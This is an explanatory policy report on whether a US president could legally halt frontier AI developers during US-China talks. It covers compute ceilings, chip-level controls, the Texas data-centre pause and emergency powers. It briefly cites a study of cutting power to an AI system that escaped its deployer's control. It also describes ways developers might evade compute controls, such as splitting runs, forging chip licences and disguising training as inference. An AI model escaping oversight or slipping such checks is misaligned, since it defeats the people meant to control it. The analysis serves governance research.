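# Can a Government Halt Its Private AI Developers During International Talks?

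## What would it mean to hold AI developers still during talks?

In an artificial intelligence (AI) standstill, every covered developer in a country stops its most advanced work while the government negotiates limits with a rival state. As of December 2026, no government had ordered one. The United States and China, which lead the field, opened a dialogue on AI in September 2026, but in both countries companies do most of the work that such a dialogue might one day limit. A US president who wanted American development to stop during negotiations would have to find legal authority to halt work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and their competitors. The government owns none of these companies, and each would fall behind if it stopped while the others continued.

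### Training, inference and the lead

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training is the process that sets them. Frontier training uses a lot of computing power to produce a model more capable than any before it. It includes later rounds of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Inference is running the finished model to answer a customer's question or do a task.

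Training and inference need very different amounts of equipment. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the training of a frontier model at 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips on which AI runs, and adds that a single cluster of only a few GPUs can then run the result. (Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that favours an international halt, though this particular point does not depend on that view.)

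Few firms can pay for training on that scale, which is usually measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Belfield expected the cost of a frontier run to reach billions and then tens of billions of dollars, and concluded that governance could concentrate on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies. That count is two years old and rests on his stated assumption that progress will keep coming mainly from more computing power. Cheaper methods would let more firms train frontier models, and a government would have more of them to stop.

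A country's lead is the time a rival would need to match its best current models. If the leader's firms stop during talks and the rival's firms keep their pace, the lead shrinks by a month for every month of talks. A country that began nine months ahead would be only three months ahead after half a year. The lead might shrink more slowly if the rival had been learning from the leader's new models, since it would have no new ones to learn from, but it would still shrink.

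### Why a leading state might stop its firms, or refuse to

One reason for a state to halt its AI developers during talks is to show good faith. If it asks a rival to accept limits while its own companies push ahead, it is offering only a promise to stop later. Stopping first means giving something up now, which the rival can take as evidence that the state is serious.

The stronger reason is to keep the subject of the talks from changing while diplomats discuss it. Suppose two governments are drafting a ban on training beyond some level of capability, and in the fourth month a company trains a model that passes it. The draft no longer covers the problem, because the model already exists. Barnett argues that deleting it would not help much, since proving to another state that every copy was gone could be infeasible. The weights of the largest openly released models take up about one terabyte,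 which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Inspectors cannot count and scrap copies of a file the way they can missiles built during arms talks. The negotiators would have to turn from controlling training to controlling inference, which means watching even small clusters of chips, and Barnett thinks that may be prohibitively difficult.

A halt on training alone would still allow some progress, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. The estimates Barnett collects range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction per year. Unless the halt also covered research, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP when the talks opened would take between about 3 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year later.

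The main argument against holding developers still is that a country could lose its lead by doing so. Barnett wants governments to keep the option of restraint, but he accepts that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind, and he concludes that almost any lasting restraint needs international verification. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary and Washington's lead official on relations with China, takes a harder line. In November 2026, he said that American labs needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using online, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

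If both countries stopped, the leader would have less to fear, but the follower would have reason to object because the gap would remain. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports roughly this reaction in China, where calls for a slowdown have looked like an American attempt to preserve an advantage. Any negotiator would therefore have to offer something to the leader for a one-sided halt, or to the follower for a mutual one.

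### Three kinds of stopping

Public argument about "pausing AI" tends to run together three tasks that need different law.

Stopping one dangerous system resembles a product recall. Officials find that a model poses a specific hazard and order its developer to withdraw it or abandon the training run. The order applies to one firm and is based on evidence about one product. The firm can dispute the evidence or fix the fault.

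Slowing an industry for safety looks more like licensing, a rule that forbids an activity unless a regulator has approved it in advance. The rule applies to every firm, and any firm that meets the standard can proceed. Belfield sketches how licensing might develop in stages. Companies would at first have to notify the government of a planned frontier training run, later to submit a risk assessment, and eventually to get a regulator's approval before starting. Operators of rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments already need such approval.

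Halting all competing firms for a diplomatic purpose is harder to fit into law than a recall or a licence, because the government's reason for acting lies outside the firms. Powers over companies usually depend on something about the company or its product, such as a deception, a defect or a risk to the public. A halt order (a binding government instruction to stop specified AI development work) would treat the most careful developer the same as the most reckless one, and no improvement in a developer's conduct would lift it. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a commentary written after a March 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause, uses the Federal Trade Commission as an example. The agency exists to protect the public from deceptive practices and unfair methods of competition, but a moratorium from it would have competitors stop and later restart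 together.

The order would also have to bind every firm at once. A developer left out would take customers and staff from the firms it covered, and the rival state would see an American industry still advancing. The Brookings commentary doubted that officials could easily list the companies and universities to cover. Belfield's count of 5 to 10 companies suggests that they could for the very largest training runs. The doubt is more justified for smaller developers, who might get close to the frontier during the talks.

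The end date would also depend on a foreign government. According to the commentary, even a fixed six-month moratorium would lead to a quarrel as it ran out, with some people wanting to extend it, some wanting to lift it and others wanting new rules, and companies could not sensibly plan hiring or investment in the meantime. A halt tied to negotiations has no fixed end date, because it lasts until the talks succeed or collapse, and a rival that wants American firms idle has a reason to keep talking. If the government asked a judge to tolerate the halt as a temporary measure, it could not tell the judge how long the halt would last.

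### Why the weapons comparison only goes so far

A government can stop its own weapons programme by instructing its staff. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests in 1958 while they negotiated, and they didn't need shareholders' consent because the state owned the bombs and the test sites. Private contractors run American weapons laboratories, but they do so for a single customer, the government, which can tell them to stop and pay them what it owes.

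A frontier AI company has shareholders who invested for growth, lenders who expect repayment out of future revenue, and customers with contracts. It also has constitutional property and speech rights that it can defend in court. The Brookings commentary predicted that any American moratorium, whether from an agency or Congress, would face an immediate legal challenge.

A government could narrow the difference by taking a direct role in AI development. Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and the companies form a partnership to carry out frontier training runs. A government with that stake could halt training much as it halts a weapons programme. But Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, so they would be little help to a president who wants a standstill for talks next spring.

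Brookings and Belfield disagree about whether outsiders could detect cheating. The Brookings commentary argues that violations of an AI moratorium would be nearly impossible to spot without a whistleblower, because data and computing power are easy to obtain, while uranium and centrifuges are scarce and have few uses. Belfield, however, finds that many steps in the supply chain for advanced AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 worldwide. His argument is stronger for the largest training runs, which need huge, visible buildings, but the commentary's concern still applies to research and smaller experiments.

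### The US-China dialogue as of December 2026

The first session took place in September as part of the eighth round of trade consultations between the two countries, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. A slowdown looked unlikely. Some American AI executives had been asking for one, and on 14 September President Donald Trump answered that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. The same day, China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering".

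After President Xi Jinping's visit to the White House later that month, the two governments issued nearly identical wording, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. Both texts establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", provide for another exchange by or in November, and create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses AI. The shared wording doesn't commit anyone to stop or slow anything. Beijing also made clear, in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), that it wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, with the bilateral talks alongside.

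Bessent set out modest aims for the next stage in a speech on 10 November. He hoped to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems and to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

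Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Standard's *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI* reported that shortly before the meeting, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not let anyone "control and stifle" the technology. The meeting produced an understanding about weapons. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not conduct major military actions autonomously.

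The understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In the Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi urged cooperation to keep AI "under human control", a much more general phrase. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relays a Fox News report that Trump also said both leaders want regulations. That is hard to reconcile with his speech of the same day, and no text shows which regulations he meant.

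The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that officials had scheduled a second session of the dialogue itself for 27 November. In early December it was still unclear whether the session had taken place or what it had produced. No public account of any of these meetings records either government offering or requesting a halt. So neither side is currently bargaining over a standstill during talks, though a government might want to be ready for one.

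If American developers had to halt development "until the talks conclude", a dispute over tariffs or gallium could determine how long the halt lasted. AI is one item in a trade negotiation whose current truce expires on 10 January 2027, and in late November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China, as VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reported. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

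### Four tests for a halt

Any legal route to a standstill has to pass four tests, and a power that passes one may fail the next.

- Is there authority? Some statute must let the government give the order, or a legislature must be able to pass one in time. The Brookings commentary found no federal or state body with clear authority to impose a moratorium on training. That was a judgement about the law of 2023, and about agencies more than about a president's emergency powers.
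- Does it reach every firm? A power that works through one company's exports, contracts or misconduct may stop that company and leave its competitors free.
- Does it reach the work that matters? An order could stop large training runs and miss reinforcement learning, research into cheaper methods, or the use of existing models to do that research. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research if they wanted to restrain progress for more than a few months.
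- Can it last? The halt has to survive lawsuits, investors and elections for as long as the negotiations take, and the government that imposes it controls only one side of the table.

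## What would a halt have to stop, and could control of chips and power stop it?

Developing a new frontier model involves several kinds of work, and an order that mentioned only "training" would let some of it continue. Satellite images can show part of this work, but the rest may leave no trace outside the company's own records.

### The work a halt would have to cover

Pre-training is the easiest part to see. In this first stage of training, tens of thousands of linked chips set a model's weights using huge quantities of text and other data. Belfield wrote in 2024 that the most capable models took months to train, used a large fraction of their developer's computing power and appeared only once or twice a year. A run like that needs an enormous building and so much electricity that a utility would notice. But the same chips can also run models for customers, so the building alone doesn't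 prove that a training run is under way. If a halt left out pre-training, the next generation of models would arrive roughly on schedule.

Reinforcement learning is harder to detect than pre-training. It starts from an existing model, and much of the computing goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks. This is a form of inference, so from outside it can look like a company answering its customers. If a halt covered only pre-training, a developer could keep improving the model it already had and sell the result as a new version.

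Research into better algorithms is even harder to detect, because researchers test most ideas on small models before a large run. These experiments need few chips and look like ordinary engineering. Barnett suggests that officials could instead track the researchers and interview them regularly about their work. That might be practical because relatively few people can do frontier research, though some of them could move to a country that refused to cooperate. If a halt did not cover this research, companies could train a better model after the talks on the chips they already had.

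Companies also use their existing models to write experimental code and analyse results. Barnett warns that a model good enough at research could drive rapid progress through inference alone, and that rules aimed at human researchers would then achieve much less. The same model on the same chips may be helping an accountant with a spreadsheet and a researcher with training code. A government could forbid the research use, but it could check compliance only through the company's internal logs.

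Data-centre construction is among the most visible industrial activities. Exempting it from a halt would matter little in the first weeks, since a site started during the talks would probably not open until long afterwards. But sites close to completion would still open, and every company would restart from a stronger position when the halt ended.

Releases are visible because customers have to be able to use the product. A halt would have to cover them to stop companies from launching models they had already trained. If it covered only releases, companies could still train new models and use them internally. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would let the Homeland Security Department order shutdowns, has a similar gap because it covers systems that a company offers to third parties. Yet Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the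 bill followed a breach at the AI platform Hugging Face that involved a model OpenAI had not released.

### How a compute threshold works

Most proposals would count a training run's arithmetic operations (FLOP) to decide whether to stop it. The total is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and the length of the run in seconds. If a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and a developer gets 40% of that speed in practice, a cluster of 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and a cluster of 100,000 would take about 29 days.

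Officials would rather regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but they often learn what a model can do only after someone has trained it. A developer can estimate beforehand how many operations the training will take. Belfield says 10²⁶ FLOP had emerged by 2024 as the threshold for extra scrutiny, while the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. Under those rules, a company that crosses the threshold takes on more duties, whereas a halt would forbid crossing it.

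The fullest proposal for such a ceiling is the "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system for blocking training runs above a chosen size, which Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Most of the team work independently, and one belongs to the campaign group PauseAI. They want controls on the chips themselves, records of who holds them, and laws that limit their production and sale, and argue that a pause would collapse without all three. They took most of the mechanisms from earlier work at Barnett's institute, so his support for a similar scheme is not independent confirmation that it would work.

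A limit on cluster size would do little unless someone also counted the operations the cluster performed over time. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention two figures that appear in regulatory proposals, 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster's capacity. A cluster of exactly that capacity, running at full speed, would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 28 hours.

A developer could evade a ceiling by splitting one large run into several smaller ones, each starting from the weights the last one produced. To prevent this, the rule has to count all the computing that went into a model. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Democrats introduced in September 2026, appears to take this approach. *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), an opinion piece hostile to the bill, says the bill would freeze every system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations and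 forbid even fine-tuning. Such a rule would catch reinforcement learning on existing models, which a limit on each new run could miss.

Developers could also spread a training run across several sites. The chips have to exchange data constantly, which used to mean putting them all in one place. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind that achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the data traffic between chips. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, though he accepts that a competent developer might evade the providers' checks.

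### How quickly research outgrows a threshold

Even if every company obeyed the ceiling, research would weaken it by making training more efficient. The estimates Barnett collects put the yearly gain in efficiency at a factor of between 3 and 60. Over six months, the gain would be the square root of that, or about 1.7 to 7.7. A company limited to 10²⁵ FLOP could then train a model that would have needed between 1.7 × 10²⁵ and 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the talks opened. To hold capability steady, a regulator would have to lower the ceiling by about 9% a month on the slowest estimate and 29% a month on the fastest.

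A ceiling lasts longer if it starts well below the frontier. At these rates, a company limited to a tenth of the computing that produced its best model would need between seven months and two years of research to match that model. If it were limited to a hundredth, it would need between a little over one year and a little over four. A government that expected talks to last a year would therefore want a ceiling far below the largest existing runs. A lower ceiling would also bring more companies under the order.

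These figures are based on past rates, which may not hold during a halt. Researchers made their earlier gains while they could run large experiments, and some methods show their benefits only at scale, so a ban on large runs might slow the research too. The research could speed up if AI systems took over more of it. A developer can also get better answers from an existing model by letting it work on a problem for longer, which a limit on training does not affect.

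Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold, lowering it when a new model matches earlier performance with fewer operations. They note that the European Commission can already change the AI Act's figure without a full vote of Parliament. During a halt, however, companies would have good reason to keep their most efficient methods secret, so the panel might learn of an improvement months late.

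### Finding the chips and the customers

To enforce a ceiling, officials first need to know where the chips are. In the United States, chip sellers, data-centre owners and utilities each hold part of that information. A 2023 executive order required companies to report large data centres and frontier training runs to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Officials could probably compile a rough register within days. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing power, and that most AI chips are in the United States. Smuggled chips and small clusters would take much longer to find. That is a serious problem for a worldwide ban, but less so for an order to a handful of well-known companies. Officials could use a register to locate data centres, but not to determine whether the chips inside were doing training or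 inference.

Cloud providers, which rent out computing in their data centres, could act faster because they can end a customer's job or close its account within hours. The government would need a provider's cooperation or legal authority over it, perhaps through the power to allocate facilities under the Defense Production Act. The Compute Pause Button includes "know your customer" checks, in which a provider verifies who wants a large amount of computing and what for. A provider that saw tens of thousands of linked chips running for weeks could reasonably infer pre-training, but it would have more trouble telling reinforcement learning from running a model for customers.

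A bigger weakness is that a duty on the provider would require Google and Meta to police themselves, because they train models in their own data centres. Belfield proposes outside auditors, who would receive anonymised reports of how much the largest data centres were used. They could also send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run. This method protects trade secrets because the auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, but it would therefore miss a training run that the company had declared as inference.

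### Controls on the chips themselves

Chip controls could make a forbidden run technically difficult. Al Ramiah and colleagues drew the readiness estimates below from earlier technical papers. The last column follows from how each control would work.

| Control | How it would work | Time needed, as estimated in 2025 | Could it stop training but allow inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed supervisor module | A second processor shares a tamper-proof box with the AI chip, counts operations and stops a run at the limit | Several years | Yes, if the module tracks which operations produced which weights |
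| Offline licensing | The chip slows down or stops when its allowance of operations runs out | Within a year | Not by itself, because inference uses the same allowance |
| Fixed sets | Equipment limits how many chips can exchange data quickly | Less than a year | Partly, because inference needs fewer linked chips |
| Model locking | The chip encrypts new weights, which are unusable elsewhere without a key | One to five years | No, because it restricts use after training |

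The supervisor module is the most precise of these. Each processor would send a receipt for its calculations along with the results. An inspector could trace the receipts for a finished model back to its random starting weights and add up every operation in between. But the module existed only as a concept when Al Ramiah and colleagues wrote about it, and manufacturers would have to redesign their chips or refit existing ones.

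Offline licensing is closer to ordinary practice. Intel already sells processors with features it can switch on later through firmware, the low-level software built into a device. A regulator could use a similar system to give each AI chip a limited allowance of operations, and impose a halt by refusing to renew it. This would work even on chips with no internet connection. The halt would also shut down customer services once the allowance ran out, unless the regulator issued separate licences for them. A well-resourced company might tamper with the firmware or forge a licence.

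A government could attempt a crude version of fixed sets without new hardware. Operators would replace fast cables with slow ones or physically separate groups of chips, and inspectors would check that nobody reconnected them. Small groups of chips could still serve customers, but conventional pre-training would become much slower. Progress in distributed training makes this method less effective each year. It is also poorly suited to restricting reinforcement learning, because separate groups of chips can generate attempts in parallel.

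If a president wanted work to stop next week, pulling cables would be the only one of these controls that could help, unless manufacturers had already installed the others. Barnett wants governments to fund chip monitoring now, because the existing work consists of prototypes and demonstrations that could not yet withstand attack by a state. A domestic halt could probably use less secure monitoring, because the adversary would be a company whose staff might report it and whose executives could face prosecution.

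The quickest way to separate training from inference may be to look at the company's own records. Barnett mentions a more invasive form of monitoring, in which a state requires full visibility into what its chips are doing. He also suggests resident inspectors, like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, though mainly to help governments follow what AI companies can do. An order could combine the two by requiring each company to list its computing jobs, stop the forbidden ones and give inspectors access to the logs. The main obstacles would be getting the legal authority and finding enough officials who could understand the logs.

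### Cutting the power

An operator can shut down its own machines in an orderly way within hours. A government would find it much harder to cut the power over the operator's objection. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), examined whether US authorities could do this to an AI system that had escaped its deployer's control. It concluded that neither federal nor state officials could act quickly within the law. If the companies refused to act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court, and cutting grid power would be a weak backstop at best. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

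A diplomatic halt would avoid some of these difficulties. Officials would know which companies and buildings they wanted to reach, and a delay of a few days would do little harm. But they could not justify the halt to a judge by pointing to a runaway system.

Grid operators can already disconnect large customers in some circumstances, but the law ties those powers to electricity shortages. Texas's Senate Bill 6, signed in 2025, requires data centres and other large non-critical users to accept power cuts when the grid operator must reduce demand to avoid a wider failure, according to Utility Dive. Large users connecting after 31 December 2025 must first install equipment that lets the operator cut their supply directly, according to the law firm Bracewell (2025). This requirement doesn't cover sites that connected earlier. Many new Texas sites will therefore have a remote switch, but the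 state would need a new legal basis to use it for a diplomatic halt.

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary act quickly by issuing emergency orders. During a winter storm in January 2026, one such order to the Texas grid operator took effect on the day it was issued and lasted until the end of 27 January, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). The order let the operator direct data centres to run their backup generators, which would have reduced demand on the grid while the computers stayed on. The Department estimated that more than 35 gigawatts of such generation was unused across the country. This backup power would be an obstacle to a government trying to stop the computing, because data centres could keep running after losing grid power.

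The legal basis for these orders is also a poor fit for a halt meant to reassure Beijing. In the Department of Energy's *DOE Emergency Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), which covers the grid that serves much of the mid-Atlantic region, the Secretary cited a sudden rise in demand and a shortage of electricity and generating facilities.

Cutting power is also the least selective of the physical controls, because a utility can't disconnect a campus's training and leave its inference running. If officials cut off only the campuses used mainly for training, companies could move the work to chips elsewhere. Cutting off every large campus would stop both kinds of work and take down services that hospitals, banks and government departments might be using. Barnett treats powering down as a last resort for when countries don't trust each other's chip monitoring. Its advantage is that a foreign inspector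 can easily check whether a machine is off.

### Texas and the data-centre moratorium bill

Texas has shown that officials can stop approvals for large new data centres within a day, but that doing so has little effect on computing already under way. On 3 August 2026, Governor Abbott told the state's utility regulator and ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, to audit every data centre seeking a connection before any more could proceed. The same day, ERCOT suspended its first group study of large power users and stopped approving the switch-on of data centres of 75 megawatts or more, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

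*Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) cited requests for more than 474 gigawatts of power, over five times the state's record demand, along with concerns about water, public subsidies and local disruption. Abbott's reasons had nothing to do with the capabilities of AI models. Much of the requested power was for speculative projects. In September, ERCOT provisionally placed projects totalling only 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier.

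The pause also had gaps. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) advised developers that it might not apply in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or to sites that generated all their own power. On 21 September, Abbott also halted environmental permits, which could have stopped some of the self-powered sites because gas-fired generators need those permits. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reported that the permit agency shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications after campaigners noticed that some construction permits were still going through.

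The agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, more than three weeks before ERCOT's audit reports were due. The first appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project (Kern, 2026, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*). The grid pause seems to have continued, since no public notice lifting it had appeared by 28 November. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott that month, has promised to keep approvals on hold until legislators pass new laws.

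Existing data centres kept running during the state's freeze, and at least one large campus may have grown. Kern reports that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at Abilene, part of OpenAI's Stargate project, by 10 September. The research group Epoch AI puts their capacity at 618 megawatts and estimates that the last two buildings came online around 1 November, though Oracle hasn't confirmed this. If Epoch is right, one of the world's largest AI sites reached its full planned size three months into the freeze.

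The proposed federal moratorium would be broader. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, would forbid anyone to start or continue "the construction or upgrading of new or existing artificial intelligence data centers". It covers any site that develops or operates AI models at scale, as well as any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. Because it applies nationwide and to construction already in progress, it would have stopped work on the last buildings at Abilene, and a company could not escape it by generating its own power.

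The bill doesn't define "upgrading", but its definition of a data centre includes equipment such as server racks, so a court might decide that replacing old chips with faster ones counts as an upgrade. If it did, the bill would freeze the country's stock of AI computing power as well as its data centre buildings.

In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), Sanders and his House co-sponsor, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, presented the bill as a pause in AI development. But the bill's text would not stop a company from training models on the chips it already has. The Energy Department would have to publish quarterly reports on each site's energy use and finances, and could inspect sites and issue subpoenas. This would create much of the register that officials now lack, though the reports would not have to cover what the chips were being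 used for.

A rough calculation suggests that a construction freeze might slow AI progress but not stop it. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the computing used to train top models grew 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years, or about 4.5 times a year. A freeze would gradually remove that source of progress, although companies could offset the loss for a while by moving chips from inference to training. Efficiency gains would continue, and even on the slowest estimate, a company with no new hardware would get three times as much from its chips after a year.

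The bill is also poorly suited to negotiations. The moratorium would end only when Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs, electricity bills and local consent, and one of those laws expressly lifted it. A president therefore could not offer to end the moratorium in exchange for an agreement with China.

### How a government could lose the option

Barnett worries that a halt will become harder to impose the longer governments wait. He says chips could spread too widely for anyone to track, better algorithms could let small clusters do what only large ones can do now, or a company could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A halt could also become politically harder if the economy came to depend on continued AI progress or if AI companies gained enough influence to block restrictions.

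Some of these changes would be easier to undo than others. Barnett rates both algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. No government can make researchers forget a method. He considers the spread of chips difficult to reverse because officials would have to find them again. A government could more easily reduce corporate influence or repair a monitoring system that someone had learned to cheat.

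These ratings are Barnett's judgements, and they concern a worldwide regime that might have to last for years. A halt of a few months at a handful of American companies could work even if some chips were missing. Algorithmic progress would be a much bigger problem, because from the first month it would let developers train more capable models without crossing a compute threshold.

Barnett doubts that anyone could recognise the point of no return before passing it, so he recommends preparing early. Governments could record where chips are and require new ones to report their location. They could also encourage small customers to rent computing from large data centres instead of buying chips, and require developers to report what their most advanced models can do. He argues that these measures would cost relatively little today and would not commit a government to a halt. They would also save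 time at the start of a halt, when officials would otherwise have to find the clusters and work out what each one was running.

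## What can a US president order under existing emergency powers?

American presidents have no general power to command private companies, so knowing where the clusters are would not give a president the right to stop them. Each order must rest on a statute or on a power the Constitution gives the president directly, and a company that thinks an order rests on neither can ask a judge to block it.

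### The steel seizure case

The Supreme Court's leading statement of that rule is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). The United States was fighting in Korea, and steelworkers planned to strike on 9 April. The evening before, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers stayed on to run the mills for the government. Truman said a stoppage would cut off supplies to the army, and that his powers as chief executive and commander in chief allowed him to prevent it.

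The companies went to court within hours. The Supreme Court ruled for them on 2 June by six votes to three, less than eight weeks after the order. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion found that neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised the seizure. Congress had considered a seizure power for labour disputes in 1947 and rejected it. Two statutes, including the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), did allow seizures under certain conditions. But the government admitted that it had not met those conditions, and it called the DPA's procedure too cumbersome for the crisis.

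Lawyers today rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which ranks presidential acts by what Congress has said about them.

- If Congress has authorised the act, the president's power is at its greatest. A halt order that fitted the words of a statute would belong here.
- If Congress has said nothing, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the result depends more on circumstances than on legal theory. A halt order with no statute behind it would start here.
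- If Congress has refused, openly or by implication, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb". Jackson put the steel seizure here.

Members of Congress introduced several bills in 2026 to stop or slow AI development, including the AI Kill Switch Act and the data-centre moratorium. A bill that never reaches a vote is weak evidence of what Congress wants. A recorded defeat would look more like Congress's 1947 rejection of seizure powers, and a president who imposed a halt afterwards would be close to Truman's position when he seized the steel mills in 1952. A White House that wanted to keep the option of a halt might therefore prefer that Congress not vote on such a bill at all if it was likely to fail.

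A president might answer that diplomacy is his job and that the halt is part of it. Jackson objected to this kind of argument. Truman had sent troops to Korea without a declaration of war, and Jackson was alarmed that a president could gain control over domestic affairs by committing forces abroad. That concern may apply even more to talks, which are much easier to start than a war.

### What declaring an emergency does

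Declaring a national emergency does not by itself give a president new powers. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president must name the statutes he intends to use, publish the declaration and send it to Congress. Agencies must then record their orders and report their spending. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which requires only a notice.

Congress can end an emergency sooner by passing a joint resolution, but the president can veto it. In 2019, both chambers voted to end Donald Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed the resolution. Democrats will take over both chambers on 3 January 2027, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each (The Rio Times, *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown*, 2026). An emergency declared for talks could therefore last as long as the president wanted. Finding a statute that lets him use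 the emergency against domestic training is harder.

### IEEPA and the foreign interest in property

Presidents usually rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the basis of most American sanctions. The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and can then use the Act's powers only against that threat. A new threat requires a new declaration, according to the text published by OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office.

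A president could probably meet this condition, for example by describing the threat as an uncontrolled AI race with China. Stopping American companies would be an odd response to a foreign threat, but judges rarely second-guess a president's decision that an emergency exists.

The Act's limited reach is a much bigger obstacle. According to PolicyRisk's *§1702 Presidential Authorities*, IEEPA lets a president block or undo almost any deal or use of property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. If an American company trained a model in Texas on chips it had paid for, the government would have to find a foreign interest in the chips or the model to use the Act.

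Foreign shareholders, such as SoftBank of Japan, a large investor in OpenAI, would not help the government much if it tried to stop training under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), because in American law a shareholder owns part of the company but not its machines. If a foreign shareholding were enough, IEEPA would cover nearly every large listed US company, and a president could use it to run much of the domestic economy. Foreign customers would not help much either, because the government could forbid a company to serve them, but the company could go on training.

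IEEPA works well for restricting Americans' dealings with foreign firms. Treasury rules that took effect under it in January 2025, for example, bar Americans from investing in Chinese firms that develop models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A halt on US developers would need a similar compute threshold, but these rules apply theirs to Chinese models.

The Supreme Court made a broad reading of IEEPA less likely in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. Trump had used the Act to put tariffs on goods from most of the world, relying on its power to "regulate" imports. On 20 February 2026, the Court ruled six to three that this did not include a power to tax them. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), law professor Alan Rozenshtein attributes the result to the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear words from Congress before they let the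 executive claim a power of great economic or political importance. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on that doctrine, however. The other three reached the same result by interpreting the text in the ordinary way.

The ruling weakens the legal case for a halt only indirectly. A halt is a prohibition, and IEEPA expressly allows a president to prohibit things. The dissenters even complained that he could now ban imports outright but could not charge even a $1 tariff on them. But judges who refused to read a power to tax into the word "regulate" would probably also refuse to find the foreign interest that IEEPA requires in every American data centre.

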